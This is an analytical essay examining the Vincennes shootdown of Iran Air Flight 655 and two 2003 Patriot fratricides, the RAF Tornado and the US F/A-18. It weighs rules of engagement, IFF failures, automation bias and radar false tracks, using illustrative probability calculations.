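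For years outsiders could not check how these rules applied to Flight 655. The redacted document that the U.S. Department of Defense published in 1988 says that the captain's primary responsibility was to defend his ship, followed by the note "Remainder of ROE [rules of engagement] deleted". It also concludes that Rogers applied the rules correctly.

The fuller text from the U.S. Department of Defense restores several of the missing instructions:

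- Ships had to identify an aircraft positively before declaring it hostile and engaging it, unless it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent.
- Ships had to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy".
- If a radio warning got no answer, the ship should try other steps, such as locking on with fire-control radar, shooting flares, flashing lights and firing warning shots.
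- If the contact kept closing and the captain judged an attack imminent, he had a right and a responsibility to act. "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."
- The most serious threat was a suicide attack, probably by a craft that behaved normally until the last moment.

The exception for hostile intent greatly weakened the requirement for positive identification. Rogers did not have to know what the aircraft was if he judged that it meant to attack, and he could base that judgment on its approach and its silence. The 1986 warning about suicide attacks, which predated the Stark rules, made it even harder for an airliner to look innocent, because a disguised attacker might also make an ordinary climb along an air route.

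The extra warning steps were poorly suited to airliners. When the aircraft was about 20 miles away, Rogers ordered his crew to illuminate it with fire-control radar, but according to the tapes, the officer coordinating the ship's air defense had still not completed the authorization a minute later. Even a lock-on would probably have gone unnoticed, because airliners normally have no equipment to detect one, and the Navy expected no reaction. Visibility that morning was eight to ten miles, so a pilot could hardly have seen flares or lights before coming within the range at which Rogers felt he had to fire.

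The rules largely explain why Rogers could fire based on the reports he had, but a workable stricter rule may not have saved the airliner. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement. Crist, however, ordered corrections to the local instruction to assume "all" tracks from Iran were enemies, and to a criterion that used altitude to identify commercial aircraft. The Department left this order out of the 1988 version.

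As a more practical safeguard, Crowe recommended that a senior officer confirm any important report, such as one of a descent, that arrives just before the captain fires. This would have changed procedure without limiting the right of self-defense. Whether the rules gave Rogers a stricter test of hostile intent is unknown because parts of the section on aircraft are still blacked out.

### Was the Vincennes an aggressive ship?

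David Carlson, who commanded the frigate Sides that morning, criticized the Vincennes in the September 1989 issue of *Proceedings*, the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* quotes him as saying that the cruiser was nicknamed "Robo Cruiser" and that, in a month of watching it, he had found its actions "consistently aggressive". He guessed that the crew wanted to prove the value of Aegis. He also thought that the Vincennes had started the fight with the gunboats, and that the Iranians, feeling threatened by its helicopter, might have fired only warning shots.

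In July 1992 John Barry, a *Newsweek* correspondent, and Roger Charles, a retired Marine officer, went further in the article "Sea of Lies". According to Roberts, they described an "overeager captain" with a panicked crew and accused the Navy of a cover-up. They reported that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters and that Fogarty's team had not interviewed some key witnesses, including the surface-warfare commander in Bahrain.

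They were right that the ship had been in Iranian waters. Fogarty found in 1988 that it entered them during the gun battle, but the Department deleted the sentence saying so before publication. Ghasemi (2004), in *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, a strongly critical account, reprints a letter in which President Reagan told Congress, the day after the shootdown, that the ship had been operating in international waters. Ghasemi adds that Crowe later admitted on television that it had been in Iranian waters.

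Hiding the fact was misleading, but entering Iranian waters did not necessarily break the rules. A ship could pursue attackers into those waters while they still posed an imminent threat, and had to stop when they no longer did. Much therefore depends on what the gunboats were doing. The fuller text from the U.S. Department of Defense gives this sequence, in Iranian time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
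| 07:42 | The surface-warfare commander sends the Vincennes north to investigate reports of gunboats near merchant ships |
| 09:45 | The ship's helicopter reports that a group of boats has fired at it; its crew saw puffs of smoke about 100 yards away |
| 09:48 | The Vincennes sees two groups of boats seven or eight miles away, which then close to about four miles |
| 10:09 | Rogers asks permission to fire, and the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, asks him to verify that the boats are not leaving |
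| 10:11 | Rogers receives permission after the ship reports that the boats are closing |
| 10:13 | The Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery open fire |

Rogers testified that he was ready to break off until the boats turned toward him. The Montgomery's captain partly supported him, saying that two boats maneuvered erratically and appeared to close, and that his lookouts had reported small-arms fire. But the Vincennes was heading for the boats at high speed, and when two groups of vessels approach each other, each can report that the other is closing. This evidence cannot show whether the boats were attacking or responding to two approaching warships. Crowe, however, held that Iran had started the fight, and he therefore considered it principally responsible for the shootdown of the airliner.

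Even if Carlson was right that Rogers was eager to fight the gunboats, that might not be why Rogers fired at the aircraft. An unnecessary gun battle would explain why the ship was fighting under an air route while its captain's attention was elsewhere, and the shootdown probably wouldn't have happened without it. But an eagerness to fight should also show in how Rogers handled the aircraft, and most of that evidence suggests he was not eager to fire.

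Rogers told Less that he intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. When it reached 20 miles, his air-warfare officer asked to fire and Rogers refused. He turned the firing key at 10:24:05, when the aircraft was between 11 and 12 miles away, and the first missile left 17 seconds later, when it was ten miles away. Crowe thought Rogers could not have waited much longer, because he needed room for another shot if the first missed, and the aircraft was already close enough to launch a Maverick. Rogers chose to wait at 20 miles, but some of the later delay may have been due to operator error. During the last minute or so, the officer coordinating the ship's air defense repeatedly pressed the wrong sequence of buttons, and the system kept prompting him to select a weapon.

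He did not use those extra miles to check the aircraft himself. He kept his screen on the gunboats and generally left the text displays to operators who, he said, read them better than he did. Crist describes this as "command by negation", in which subordinates act and report, and the captain steps in to overrule them. This way of commanding mattered, but it is different from looking for a fight. Roberts reports that Rogers, in his book, denied that the crew had panicked and pointed to its skill in similar training encounters.

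Between 2 June and 2 July, US ships in the Gulf challenged 125 Iranian military aircraft, and Fogarty's report mentions no missile fired as a result. The USS Halsey warned away an F-14 the day before the shootdown. Crews could therefore meet Iranian fighters without firing, but the report does not describe any of these ships as being in a gun battle at the time. The closest parallel is the USS Wainwright, which did fire on 18 April, during a day of fighting in the same area. Its target, which really was a fighter, an F-4, had ignored repeated warnings and kept closing. The Wainwright's captain had therefore responded to much the same signs as the Vincennes's captain, and in the same way.

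Carlson's impressions still have some value as evidence because he was a professional who had watched the Vincennes operate for a month. But he published them after the shootdown, when the outcome was known. They would carry more weight alongside a log comparing the ship's earlier encounters with those of other ships. The Vincennes does not stand out in the available figures. The USS Spruance issued the most challenges, probably because it was stationed at the eastern entrance to the strait.

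### The same aircraft seen from the Sides

The Sides also tracked Flight 655 and had locked a fire-control radar on it within about a minute of take-off. Carlson told the inquiry that he had judged it no threat because its path would not bring it close to his ship, he doubted the F-14's ability to attack ships, it gave off no radar signals, and earlier flights had behaved similarly. He noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to the Iranian patrol plane.

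Only the first of these reasons depended on where the Sides was. Rogers could have weighed the other three, though he had less time and had received a false report that the aircraft was descending. Carlson also had less to lose from a mistake, because the aircraft was heading for someone else's ship. He gave his reasons after learning that it was an airliner, so hindsight may have improved them. His decision to turn his attention elsewhere is better evidence of what he thought at the time, since he made it before the Vincennes launched its missiles.

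Carlson had not identified the aircraft as an airliner. He had considered what an F-14 could do and still decided that this one was not dangerous, so believing it was an F-14 did not by itself require anyone to fire. Two of his operators took the aircraft for a "Haj flight", the crews' name for this regular service, and said they had told the ship's tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing it. The U.S. Naval Institute says that Carlson did not learn until minutes after the airliner fell that his specialists had correctly identified its commercial transponder.

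A correct identification was therefore possible with the evidence available at the time, which counts against ambiguity as a full explanation. But even on a ship outside the gun battle, the identification did not reach that ship's captain. Such failures could happen without combat stress, though stress may have made them more likely on the Vincennes.

Carlson's judgment did not reach Rogers either. Carlson wrote in *Proceedings* that he "wondered aloud in disbelief" when the Vincennes announced that it would fire, but did not think to press for another look at the IFF evidence. By then the Sides was under Rogers's tactical control. A radio call from Carlson would have given Rogers an opinion from outside his own CIC.

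### The radio warnings and the ICAO inquiry

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, held its own inquiry in 1988. According to Ghasemi, it found that the Americans sent their warnings on the wrong frequency and addressed them to an "Iranian F-14" that did not exist.

This is only partly right as a summary of what was broadcast. Fogarty counted nine warnings. Five went out on the military distress frequency, and some addressed an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14". The task force had already told its ships that commercial aircraft would not answer on that frequency. The other four used the civilian distress frequency, which the airliner's pilot could have heard. The three from the Vincennes addressed an unknown or unidentified aircraft and gave its course, speed, and either position or altitude, so the pilot would have had to work out that they were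 meant for him. The last came from the Sides and apparently included the airliner's transponder code, which would have made the intended recipient much clearer.

Fogarty agreed that the warnings were ambiguous. He thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency, because he was busy climbing and talking to two air traffic control centers. Crowe called the failure to monitor the distress frequency "significantly negligent". The Navy was also partly at fault, because each ship had only one radio for civilian frequencies. It was tuned to the distress channel, and changing its preset frequencies could take an hour. The Vincennes therefore could not quickly call the pilot on the channel he was using, although, according to Ghasemi, he spoke to controllers in English seconds before the launch.

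Whoever was more at fault, the pilot's silence said little about his intentions. Rogers and Crowe gave it more weight than it deserved.

### How likely was an attack?

Bayes' rule can show how much each cue should have mattered. You start with the odds that the aircraft is attacking and multiply them by a likelihood ratio for each new cue. The ratio is the probability of seeing that cue from an attacker divided by the probability of seeing it from an airliner. The following calculation uses real counts, but it is only an illustration because the likelihood ratios are invented.

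The starting odds that the aircraft was an airliner depend heavily on what one counts. In the month before the shootdown, US ships challenged 125 Iranian military aircraft and two airliners, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. By that count, a challenged aircraft had less than a 2% chance of being an airliner. But the airfield had ten airline flights scheduled for 3 July, while US ships had challenged seven F-14s, all after 17 June, or about one every two days. Comparing those daily rates gives odds of about 20 to 1 in favor of an airliner.

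Selection effects distort both figures. Ships challenge aircraft that already look suspicious, so the first figure is a poor measure of how common airliners were. About 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Oman control center in a single week that July, but crews had challenged only two airliners in a month because they usually recognized airliners and left them alone. Starting from the challenge record and then adding the cues that led to the challenge, such as a closing course, would also count those cues twice.

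The second figure is exaggerated in the other direction. The ten listings share six flight numbers and six departure times, so they probably describe six aircraft, some making several stops. Only Flight 655 was due to cross the Gulf, and the others were going to Iranian cities. The count of F-14s also omits any that no ship challenged. The fuller text from the U.S. Department of Defense lists one F-14 patrol from Bandar Abbas on each of the eight days before the shootdown. On three of the last four of those days, the patrol began at 10:30 Iranian time. Flight 655 took off at 10:17 on the day it was shot down.

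One airliner and one F-14 patrol were due over the Gulf that morning, so the odds that an unidentified aircraft was an F-14 were roughly even. That seems a fairer starting point than either extreme, but it still treats every F-14 as an attacker. The last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship had been in February, so none of the 125 military aircraft challenged in June and early July had made one. The gun battle made an attack more likely than on an ordinary day, as the fighting of 18 April had shown, but that single day is very little evidence.

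Suppose that nearly all attackers and about half of airliners in this position ignore radio warnings. Silence is then about twice as likely from an attacker as from an airliner. Suppose also that a descent toward the ship is ten times as likely from an attacker, and a steady climb five times as likely from an airliner. The table gives the resulting probability of an attack.

| Starting odds, attacker to airliner | At the start | After silence | After silence and a reported descent | After silence and the actual climb |
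|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 to 2 (challenge record) | 98% | 99% | 99.9% | 96% |
| 1 to 1 (flights due over the Gulf) | 50% | 67% | 95% | 29% |
| 1 to 20 (airfield traffic) | 5% | 9% | 50% | 2% |

Someone who starts from the challenge record will expect an attack whatever the altitude. In the other two rows, altitude matters most. Replacing the falsely reported descent with the actual climb divides the odds of an attack by 50.

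### How sure did he have to be?

A captain can reasonably fire without being certain, because holding fire is also risky. Let p be the probability that the aircraft is attacking, and assume for now that it is an airliner if it is not attacking. L(airliner) is the loss from shooting down an airliner. L(ship) is the expected loss if an attacker gets through, which is the harm from a hit multiplied by the chance of one.

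1. If he fires, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L(airliner).
2. If he holds fire, the expected loss is p × L(ship).
3. Firing has the lower expected loss when p × L(ship) > (1 − p) × L(airliner).
4. Rearranging gives p > L(airliner) / (L(airliner) + L(ship)).

If L(airliner) is 290, the number of deaths on Flight 655, and the expected loss on the ship is also 290, the captain should fire when an attack is more than 50% likely. If the expected loss on the ship is only 30, because most attacks would fail or do limited damage, he should be about 91% sure of an attack before firing. If he counts the danger to his crew as equivalent to 870 deaths, 25% is enough. The formula also assumes he has to choose now. At 20 miles he could wait and learn more at little risk, but by ten miles waiting had become dangerous.

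This helps to explain the disagreement between Crist and Crowe. With even starting odds, the false report of a descent gives a 95% chance of an attack, enough to justify firing under all three thresholds. The actual climb gives 29%, enough only under the lowest. If Rogers needed to be at least 50% sure, Crist was right that the report could have changed his decision. Crowe's view that it probably made no difference makes more sense if the threshold was very low. His demand that the aircraft be proved harmless amounts to a low threshold, as does an order not to absorb a first attack. Ghasemi cites an analysis by the International Strategic Studies Association that gives the ship's great expense as another reason for a readiness to fire.

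Crowe's claim that the F-14 label was not critical is harder to defend. The label made an attack seem more likely and a mistaken shootdown seem less deadly. An aircraft marked "unidentified assumed hostile" might still have been carrying hundreds of people, but if Rogers was sure he was looking at an F-14, the worst mistake he could make was to kill a harmless crew of two. With an expected loss of 30 lives on the ship, that lowers the threshold for firing from 91% to about 6%.

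## The British Tornado shot down by a Patriot battery in March 2003

In Kuwait in 2003, the Patriot battery's computer misidentified Tornado ZG710, and the soldiers watching its display read it correctly. On the Vincennes, crew members reported that the airliner was diving although the computer had correctly measured its climb. Whether the Tornado shootdown was a case of automation bias, as it first appears, depends on what else the soldiers could have consulted in about a minute.

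### The flight and the launch

ZG710 was the second of a pair of Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main was the pilot and Flight Lieutenant David Williams the navigator. Before engine start, the ground crew tested Mode 4, the aircraft's encrypted IFF reply, and it worked. Under the procedures of the time, they did not test the other modes. A British anti-aircraft unit that regularly queried departing aircraft logged no fault. On the way back into Kuwaiti airspace, the aircrew did their checks and noted that the IFF switches were in the right positions.

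The transponder had probably failed by then. The RAF's Board of Inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence summarized in May 2004, found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any IFF query during the mission. The board thought the most likely cause was a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. It ruled out external damage and concluded that Williams had not switched the system off, deliberately or by accident.

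The lack of replies may be partly due to a lack of queries. In his MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) found no mention in the official reports of any air traffic controller querying the aircraft in flight. He also thought the anti-aircraft unit might have failed to query it after take-off.

Main began his descent from 23,000 feet, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). McCarthy describes it as a combat landing, in which a pilot stays high until close to the base and then dives toward the runway. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track by IFF, got no reply, and fired. The missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, and neither airman had tried to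 eject.

### The American and British findings

Both governments published their conclusions on 14 May 2004. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder. It found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*. Nobody faced charges or discipline.

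The British board also found that the transponder had failed, but listed the failure as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot battery. The board did not rank the factors, so the last column of this table is inferred from its findings.

| Factor | The board's reasoning | Would changing it alone have saved the aircraft? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and should have been "much tauter" and based on the known Iraqi threat | Probably, if the narrower criteria had excluded the Tornado's flight path |
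| Rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles | They were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft | Depends on the new rule |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system; they trained on generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or on false alarms | Probably, if the crew had waited |
| The battery's isolation | Its communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked the wider air picture | Quite likely, with a working data link |
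| The battery's IFF procedures | It had no Mode 1 codes loaded | Only if the Tornado could still reply in Mode 1 |
| The Tornado's IFF | A Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot | Yes |
| Routing and airspace control | The authors of the return procedures had not allowed for the batteries' positions and missile arcs | Possibly, if the aircraft had taken another route |
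| Instructions to aircrew | They were misleading about flying without IFF | Probably not |

The missing Mode 1 codes may have made no difference. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used this unencrypted mode, so the codes would normally have given the battery a second way to recognize friendly aircraft. But if the Tornado's whole IFF system had lost power, it could not have replied in any mode. The instructions to aircrew are also a doubtful cause, because Main and Williams did not know their transponder had failed and so had no reason to follow the procedures for returning without one. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended querying every aircraft after take-off to check that its IFF replied, and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

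### Over-trust or nothing else to go on

A crew that ignores good evidence against a computer's label trusts the computer too much, but a crew with no other evidence has to depend on it. In the second case, the explanation must include whoever left the crew without other evidence. Either crew may fire at a friendly aircraft, so the shot alone cannot show whether the crew trusted the computer too much or had nothing else to depend on.

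The computer already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, so anyone who took the label and the lack of a reply as two separate signs of a missile was counting the same evidence twice. The lack of a reply was also weak evidence, because Mode 4 often failed. The Defense Science Board later wrote that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises.

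The crew had little access to anyone better informed, since they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The British board thought that a better view of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. McCarthy argues that the radio relay was too slow to help once the alarm appeared, leaving Mode 4 as the crew's only means of identification.

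McCarthy is persuasive about that last minute, but the relay could have helped earlier. He notes that the battalion could have used it to pass on narrower classification criteria, which the crew could have typed in by hand. The crew could also have entered Mode 1 codes manually if they had obtained them from another source.

If the crew overlooked any evidence, it was most likely the aircraft's speed. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of Patriot, raised the point in The Register's *Patriot missile*. The American HARM, which he said was the only anti-radiation missile in the theater, flies at about Mach 2, twice the speed of sound, while the Tornado could hardly have exceeded Mach 0.8. If the crew could see the track's speed, they had evidence that did not depend on a transponder.

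But the crew may not have known that the speed was suspicious. The computer's criteria covered many kinds of missile, perhaps including slower ones, and the crew had not trained on the specific threat from Iraq. It is also unclear what they looked at. MIT Technology Review describes a control station that displays the computer's conclusions as icons, and the public accounts of the shootdown mention only the symbol for an anti-radiation missile.

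The published distances do not help much. The Times put the Tornado about 16 miles from the battery, or one minute's flying time, but that implies a speed of 960 miles per hour, well above the speed of sound. At 800 feet per second, roughly Postol's estimate, the flight would have taken about a minute and 45 seconds. BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) gives 16 miles as the distance to the Tornado's own base. The battery's location is also uncertain. The Times placed it on the Iraqi border, while McCarthy placed it near Camp Doha, a US base in Kuwait.

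Postol also inferred that the battery's data recorder had been off. The Ministry of Defence listed the aircraft's recorder, the wreckage and witness statements among the board's evidence, but no recording from the Patriot. If Postol was right, much of what is known about the Patriot crew's last minute before firing rests on their own recollections. But the Americans did supply some technical data. The *Twenty-First Report* of the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee says that the inquiry took 12 months partly because investigators had trouble getting US data in a format they could use. It is unclear whether the data included a recording from the battery.

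The crew could also have tested the label by waiting. The British board found that if they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. An aircraft descending toward a runway may briefly point at a nearby radar, but a missile homing on the radar has to keep coming toward it. The crew had learned to engage early instead. The board's published findings do not specify how long the crew would have had to wait, or whether they could still have stopped a real missile afterward.

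A crew that has been given good reason to expect false alarms can also trust a machine too much, even without seeing contrary evidence. These soldiers probably had not been given such a reason. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal paper on lessons from the war, reported that Patriot sites had not shared information about anomalies. It also described general knowledge of Patriot's set-up data, and of how they affected the air battle, as "minimal". So even soldiers who knew the system's controls may not have known how broad its criteria were.

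The evidence for automation bias in this crew is therefore weak. They accepted a wrong label, but it is not established that they could see the aircraft's speed and understand what it meant, or that they could safely have waited. There is much better evidence that the Army had made its crews dependent on the computer and taught them to trust it.

The Ministry of Defence did not say whether the battery was in semi-automatic or automatic mode, so it is also unclear how much the crew did to cause the launch. The Ministry wrote that the crew launched the missile, which suggests a deliberate decision, but Hawley links both 2003 losses to the Army's reliance on automatic operation. If the battery was in automatic mode, the crew's error may have been a failure to intervene.

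### How the label allowed the crew to fire

The battery had no assigned role against aircraft, so an unidentified aircraft would not ordinarily have been a target for it. The wrong label changed this:

1. The Tornado's descent and the lack of an IFF reply met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile.
2. The display showed the missile heading for the battery itself.
3. The rules of engagement let the crew fire at such a missile in self-defense.
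4. Their training told them to do so early.

Captain Rogers had to judge an aircraft's intent from several signs, whereas the computer's classification seems to have settled the question for the Patriot crew. By misclassifying the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the computer also wrongly indicated that the crew could shoot it.

The British board gave little explanation of its criticism of the rules. It faulted them partly for letting a friendly aircraft be classified as a missile, but it was the computer that classified the aircraft. Nor does the published summary propose a better rule. Three possible changes show how hard it would have been to write one:

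- **Confirmation from a second source.** This would probably have saved the Tornado. But the isolated battery could hardly have obtained confirmation in a minute, so it might also have been unable to defend itself against a real missile.
- **Permission from a higher command.** After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defense without specific approval. Hawley thought this was often impractical against ballistic missiles because there was too little time to ask.
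- **Waiting as long as safely possible.** This is the most promising change, given the board's view that a delay would probably have led the computer to reclassify the aircraft. Its cost depends on how close an anti-radiation missile can come before Patriot can no longer stop it.

The Army could also have narrowed the criteria without changing the rules, but the computer might then have missed an unfamiliar missile. According to The Times, Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground forces during the war, though nobody could have known that on 23 March.

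The people who prepared the system could still have compared the risks before the war and seen that, with a huge number of friendly flights, even a rare failure could matter. The U.S. Army (2004) counted more than 41,000 coalition sorties. Suppose that one in 1,000 returned with a dead transponder, and that one in ten of those briefly flew like an anti-radiation missile. That would produce about four false alarms. These rates are invented, but under them most alarms would be false unless Iraq fired more than four anti-radiation missiles.

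### Training, experience and fear

The board's findings on training are evidence of command culture, but not of an aggressive commander. Hawley likewise thought the crews in both 2003 losses had done what they were trained to do. No public account describes how this crew or its commander behaved in earlier encounters.

The board called the crew "fully trained", but at an inquest in Oxford in October 2006, the coroner, Andrew Walker, said that their training had been inadequate, BBC News reported. He also criticized the decision to place the battery so close to a busy flight path and called the deaths "entirely avoidable". Both descriptions of the training could be right if the soldiers completed a course that left out what they needed. Walker's remark that the deaths were avoidable is also fair, since several changes would probably have prevented them, but most of those changes were up to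 people outside the battery's control station.

The Times described the Patriot crew as inexperienced, without saying how long they had served or spent at the controls. Neither the Ministry of Defence's summary nor Caplin's written statement to Parliament mentions inexperience. A more experienced crew might have been quicker to suspect a false alarm, but there is no comparison with other crews to test this.

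The crew had good reason to fear a missile attack. Iraq had fired missiles at US forces in Kuwait on 20 March, and officials did not yet know whether they carried chemical or biological agents (Garamone, 2003, *Iraq launches missiles into Kuwait*). A soldier from another Patriot battalion recalled in HistoryNet that his unit, newly arrived near Kuwait City, had four missile alarms that night. The soldiers put on gas masks and crowded into a metal shipping container, where several passed out from the heat. *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* (Boese) reports that Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the war and let six more fall because of where they were due to land.

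But these accounts do not show how the crew that shot down the Tornado felt, and combat stress is not needed to explain what they saw. Their display showed an anti-radiation missile, so they did not misread harmless data as a threat, as members of the Vincennes's crew apparently did. Scenario fulfillment also fits poorly, because the crew had been watching for ballistic missiles and the computer reported a different weapon. Fear might have made them less willing to wait, but they had already been trained not to.

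### What other people knew about the aircraft

A careful observer with only the battery's information could not have been sure what ZG710 was. The battery received no IFF response, and the aircraft's descent met criteria that some friendly aircraft could also meet. Situational ambiguity therefore explains this shootdown better than it explains the Vincennes shootdown, where specialists on the Sides identified the airliner correctly.

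But the coalition as a whole had much more information. Planners had assigned the Tornado its mission, and Main was following the published speeds and heights for returning to Ali Al Salem. The air operations center in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of air defenses, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the US Army's Patriots. The two headquarters had liaison staff, yet the board found a breakdown in planning and communication. Much of the ambiguity arose because this breakdown kept existing information from reaching the battery.

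The Patriot crew may have missed a useful clue from the first Tornado in the pair, which returned safely. If its transponder was working and the battery had tracked it shortly before, the crew had some reason to expect another friendly aircraft behind it. The Ministry of Defence's summary does not record the distance between the two Tornados or whether the battery had tracked the first.

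## The F/A-18 shot down in April 2003 and the studies of Patriot crews

On Monday 24 March 2003, the day after the loss of the Tornado, an American F-16 fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf, in Iraq, after the battery's radar locked on to the jet. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*. Some accounts, including StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), date the incident to Tuesday 25 March, but that was when US Central Command announced it. The command's spokesman said the F-16 had fired on Monday, as did a defense official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003), an AFP report datelined 25 March.

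The F-16 pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile system, according to the Defense Science Board. Patriot crews therefore had some reason to fear anti-radiation missiles, although a friendly aircraft had fired this one.

### The order that launched the missiles

Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18C was one of a pair returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a bombing raid. Military officials said that it went down at about 3:45 p.m. Eastern time on 2 April, as Garamone, in *Coalition land forces approaching Baghdad*, reported. In Iraq that was around midnight. Central Command released a summary of its investigation 20 months later. Combined with later accounts, it gives this sequence:

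1. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its battalion's command center, which also designated the jet's flight path as a missile track.
2. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front reported a missile too, and concluded that it was the target.
3. The tactical director, the officer in charge of the battalion's engagements, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
4. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready.

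The first two steps come from the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) and the last two from Hawley's 2017 account. According to Hawley, after the Tornado shootdown units began keeping their launchers on standby while leaving the computer in automatic mode, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before the system could fire. The standby setting was the last barrier to a launch, and the tactical director's order removed it. Hawley believes the director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode.

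The other accounts mostly support this. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for the Dallas television station KTVT, cites unnamed sources who said the order to bring the launchers up to operate "cocked the gun" for an automated launch. According to Central Command's summary, as quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command center ordered the battery "to launch status". The Washington Post paraphrased the same summary as an order to launch two missiles, but the quoted wording is better evidence.

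Hawley's accounts conflict on when the standby practice began. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he wrote that some units adopted it after the two fratricides, which would be too late to affect the second. His later version is more likely to be right, because an order to make launchers ready implies that they were not ready already.

If Hawley is right, the tactical director made no separate decision to fire the missile that killed White, so automation bias is a poor description of the last step. He would have misunderstood what the system would do next, which human-factors specialists call a mode error. An officer who distrusted the computer's labels could have made the same mistake. The public accounts do not show whether the soldiers at the battery, who carried out the tactical director's order, expected a launch.

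Automation bias may still explain why he and the others accepted the track. Riggs's sources said the display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at the second battery, Echo. The crew could have called up the track's speed, which might have shown that it was an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone checked. With only seconds until the predicted impact, a director who had to give a separate order to fire might well have given it. The lack of a separate order mattered only if requiring one would have allowed time to check the speed.

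Another crew made the check that night. Alpha Battery was about 100 miles farther south when its display changed the second F/A-18 from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile. According to Riggs, its officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and did not fire. Alpha is the closest Patriot parallel to the frigate Sides, whose captain judged the Iranian airliner harmless. Comparing Alpha with the crew that fired is similarly imperfect, because Alpha had more time. Still, the episode shows that soldiers using the same system could doubt a missile label with good reason.

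The Army board's criticism of the tactical director concerned the seconds after launch. NBC News reported that Navy officials told White's father the pilot had radioed that he saw two launches, and that the missiles destroyed the jet less than ten seconds later. If so, the director had less than ten seconds to realize that the launchers had fired, doubt the track and order an abort. That makes Hawley's charge that the board showed hindsight bias more convincing. Central Command's spokeswoman told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

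### False tracks

Echo's battalion had been seeing false missiles for weeks. In February 2003, Riggs was embedded with it in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations center shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An officer wrote daily reports about false tracks, and the battalion commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon. The company's trainer could not reproduce the tracks for practice.

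The crew that shot down the Tornado had probably received no warning of false alarms, but Echo's crew had seen many, so their trust in the track on 2 April is harder to explain. According to Riggs's sources, it was partly because the symbol looked highly credible and unlike any false track the crew had seen before.

*PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) quotes Riggs as saying that some of the tracks matched nothing in the sky and others were friendly aircraft. Hawley has blamed each of these two faults for White's death. In 2007 he wrote that the computer had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, but in 2017 he wrote that radar interference had created a false missile track. In this later version, the interceptor switched on its seeker as it approached the supposed missile, and the seeker found the F/A-18.

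How much blame the crew could deserve depends partly on whether the computer mislabeled a real aircraft or displayed a false track. If it mislabeled a real aircraft, the aircraft's speed should have contradicted the label. A false track might have had a speed that looked right for a missile, in which case checking it would have reinforced the mistake. Alpha's officers held fire after examining the data on the second jet, which suggests that the data looked wrong for a missile, though the two tracks may have had different causes.

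Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, proposes a way that interference could create a convincing missile. It works as follows:

1. A radar measures an object's distance by timing the echo of its own pulse.
2. A second Patriot radar in the same operating mode illuminates the same aircraft, and its pulse also bounces off toward the first radar.
3. If that reflection arrives slightly later than the true echo, the first radar's computer treats it as an echo from something farther away.
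4. The false range exceeds the true one by half the extra distance that the late signal appears to have traveled. For a delay of 0.1 milliseconds, this is 300,000 km/s × 0.0001 s ÷ 2, or 15 kilometers.
5. The ghost appears in the same direction as the aircraft but farther out, and therefore higher.

The ghost moves as the aircraft moves. Postol calculates that for some aircraft altitudes and distances between the radars, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a short-range Iraqi missile.

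Soldiers told Riggs that they had never seen such tracks before operating in Kuwait, where many batteries were close together, which fits Postol's hypothesis. But an internal Army document that Riggs cites describes false tracks at a battery in Jordan before the invasion. If no other Patriot radar was operating near that battery, the hypothesis cannot explain those tracks. Investigators could not replay the data from the night of 2 April to test the hypothesis because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

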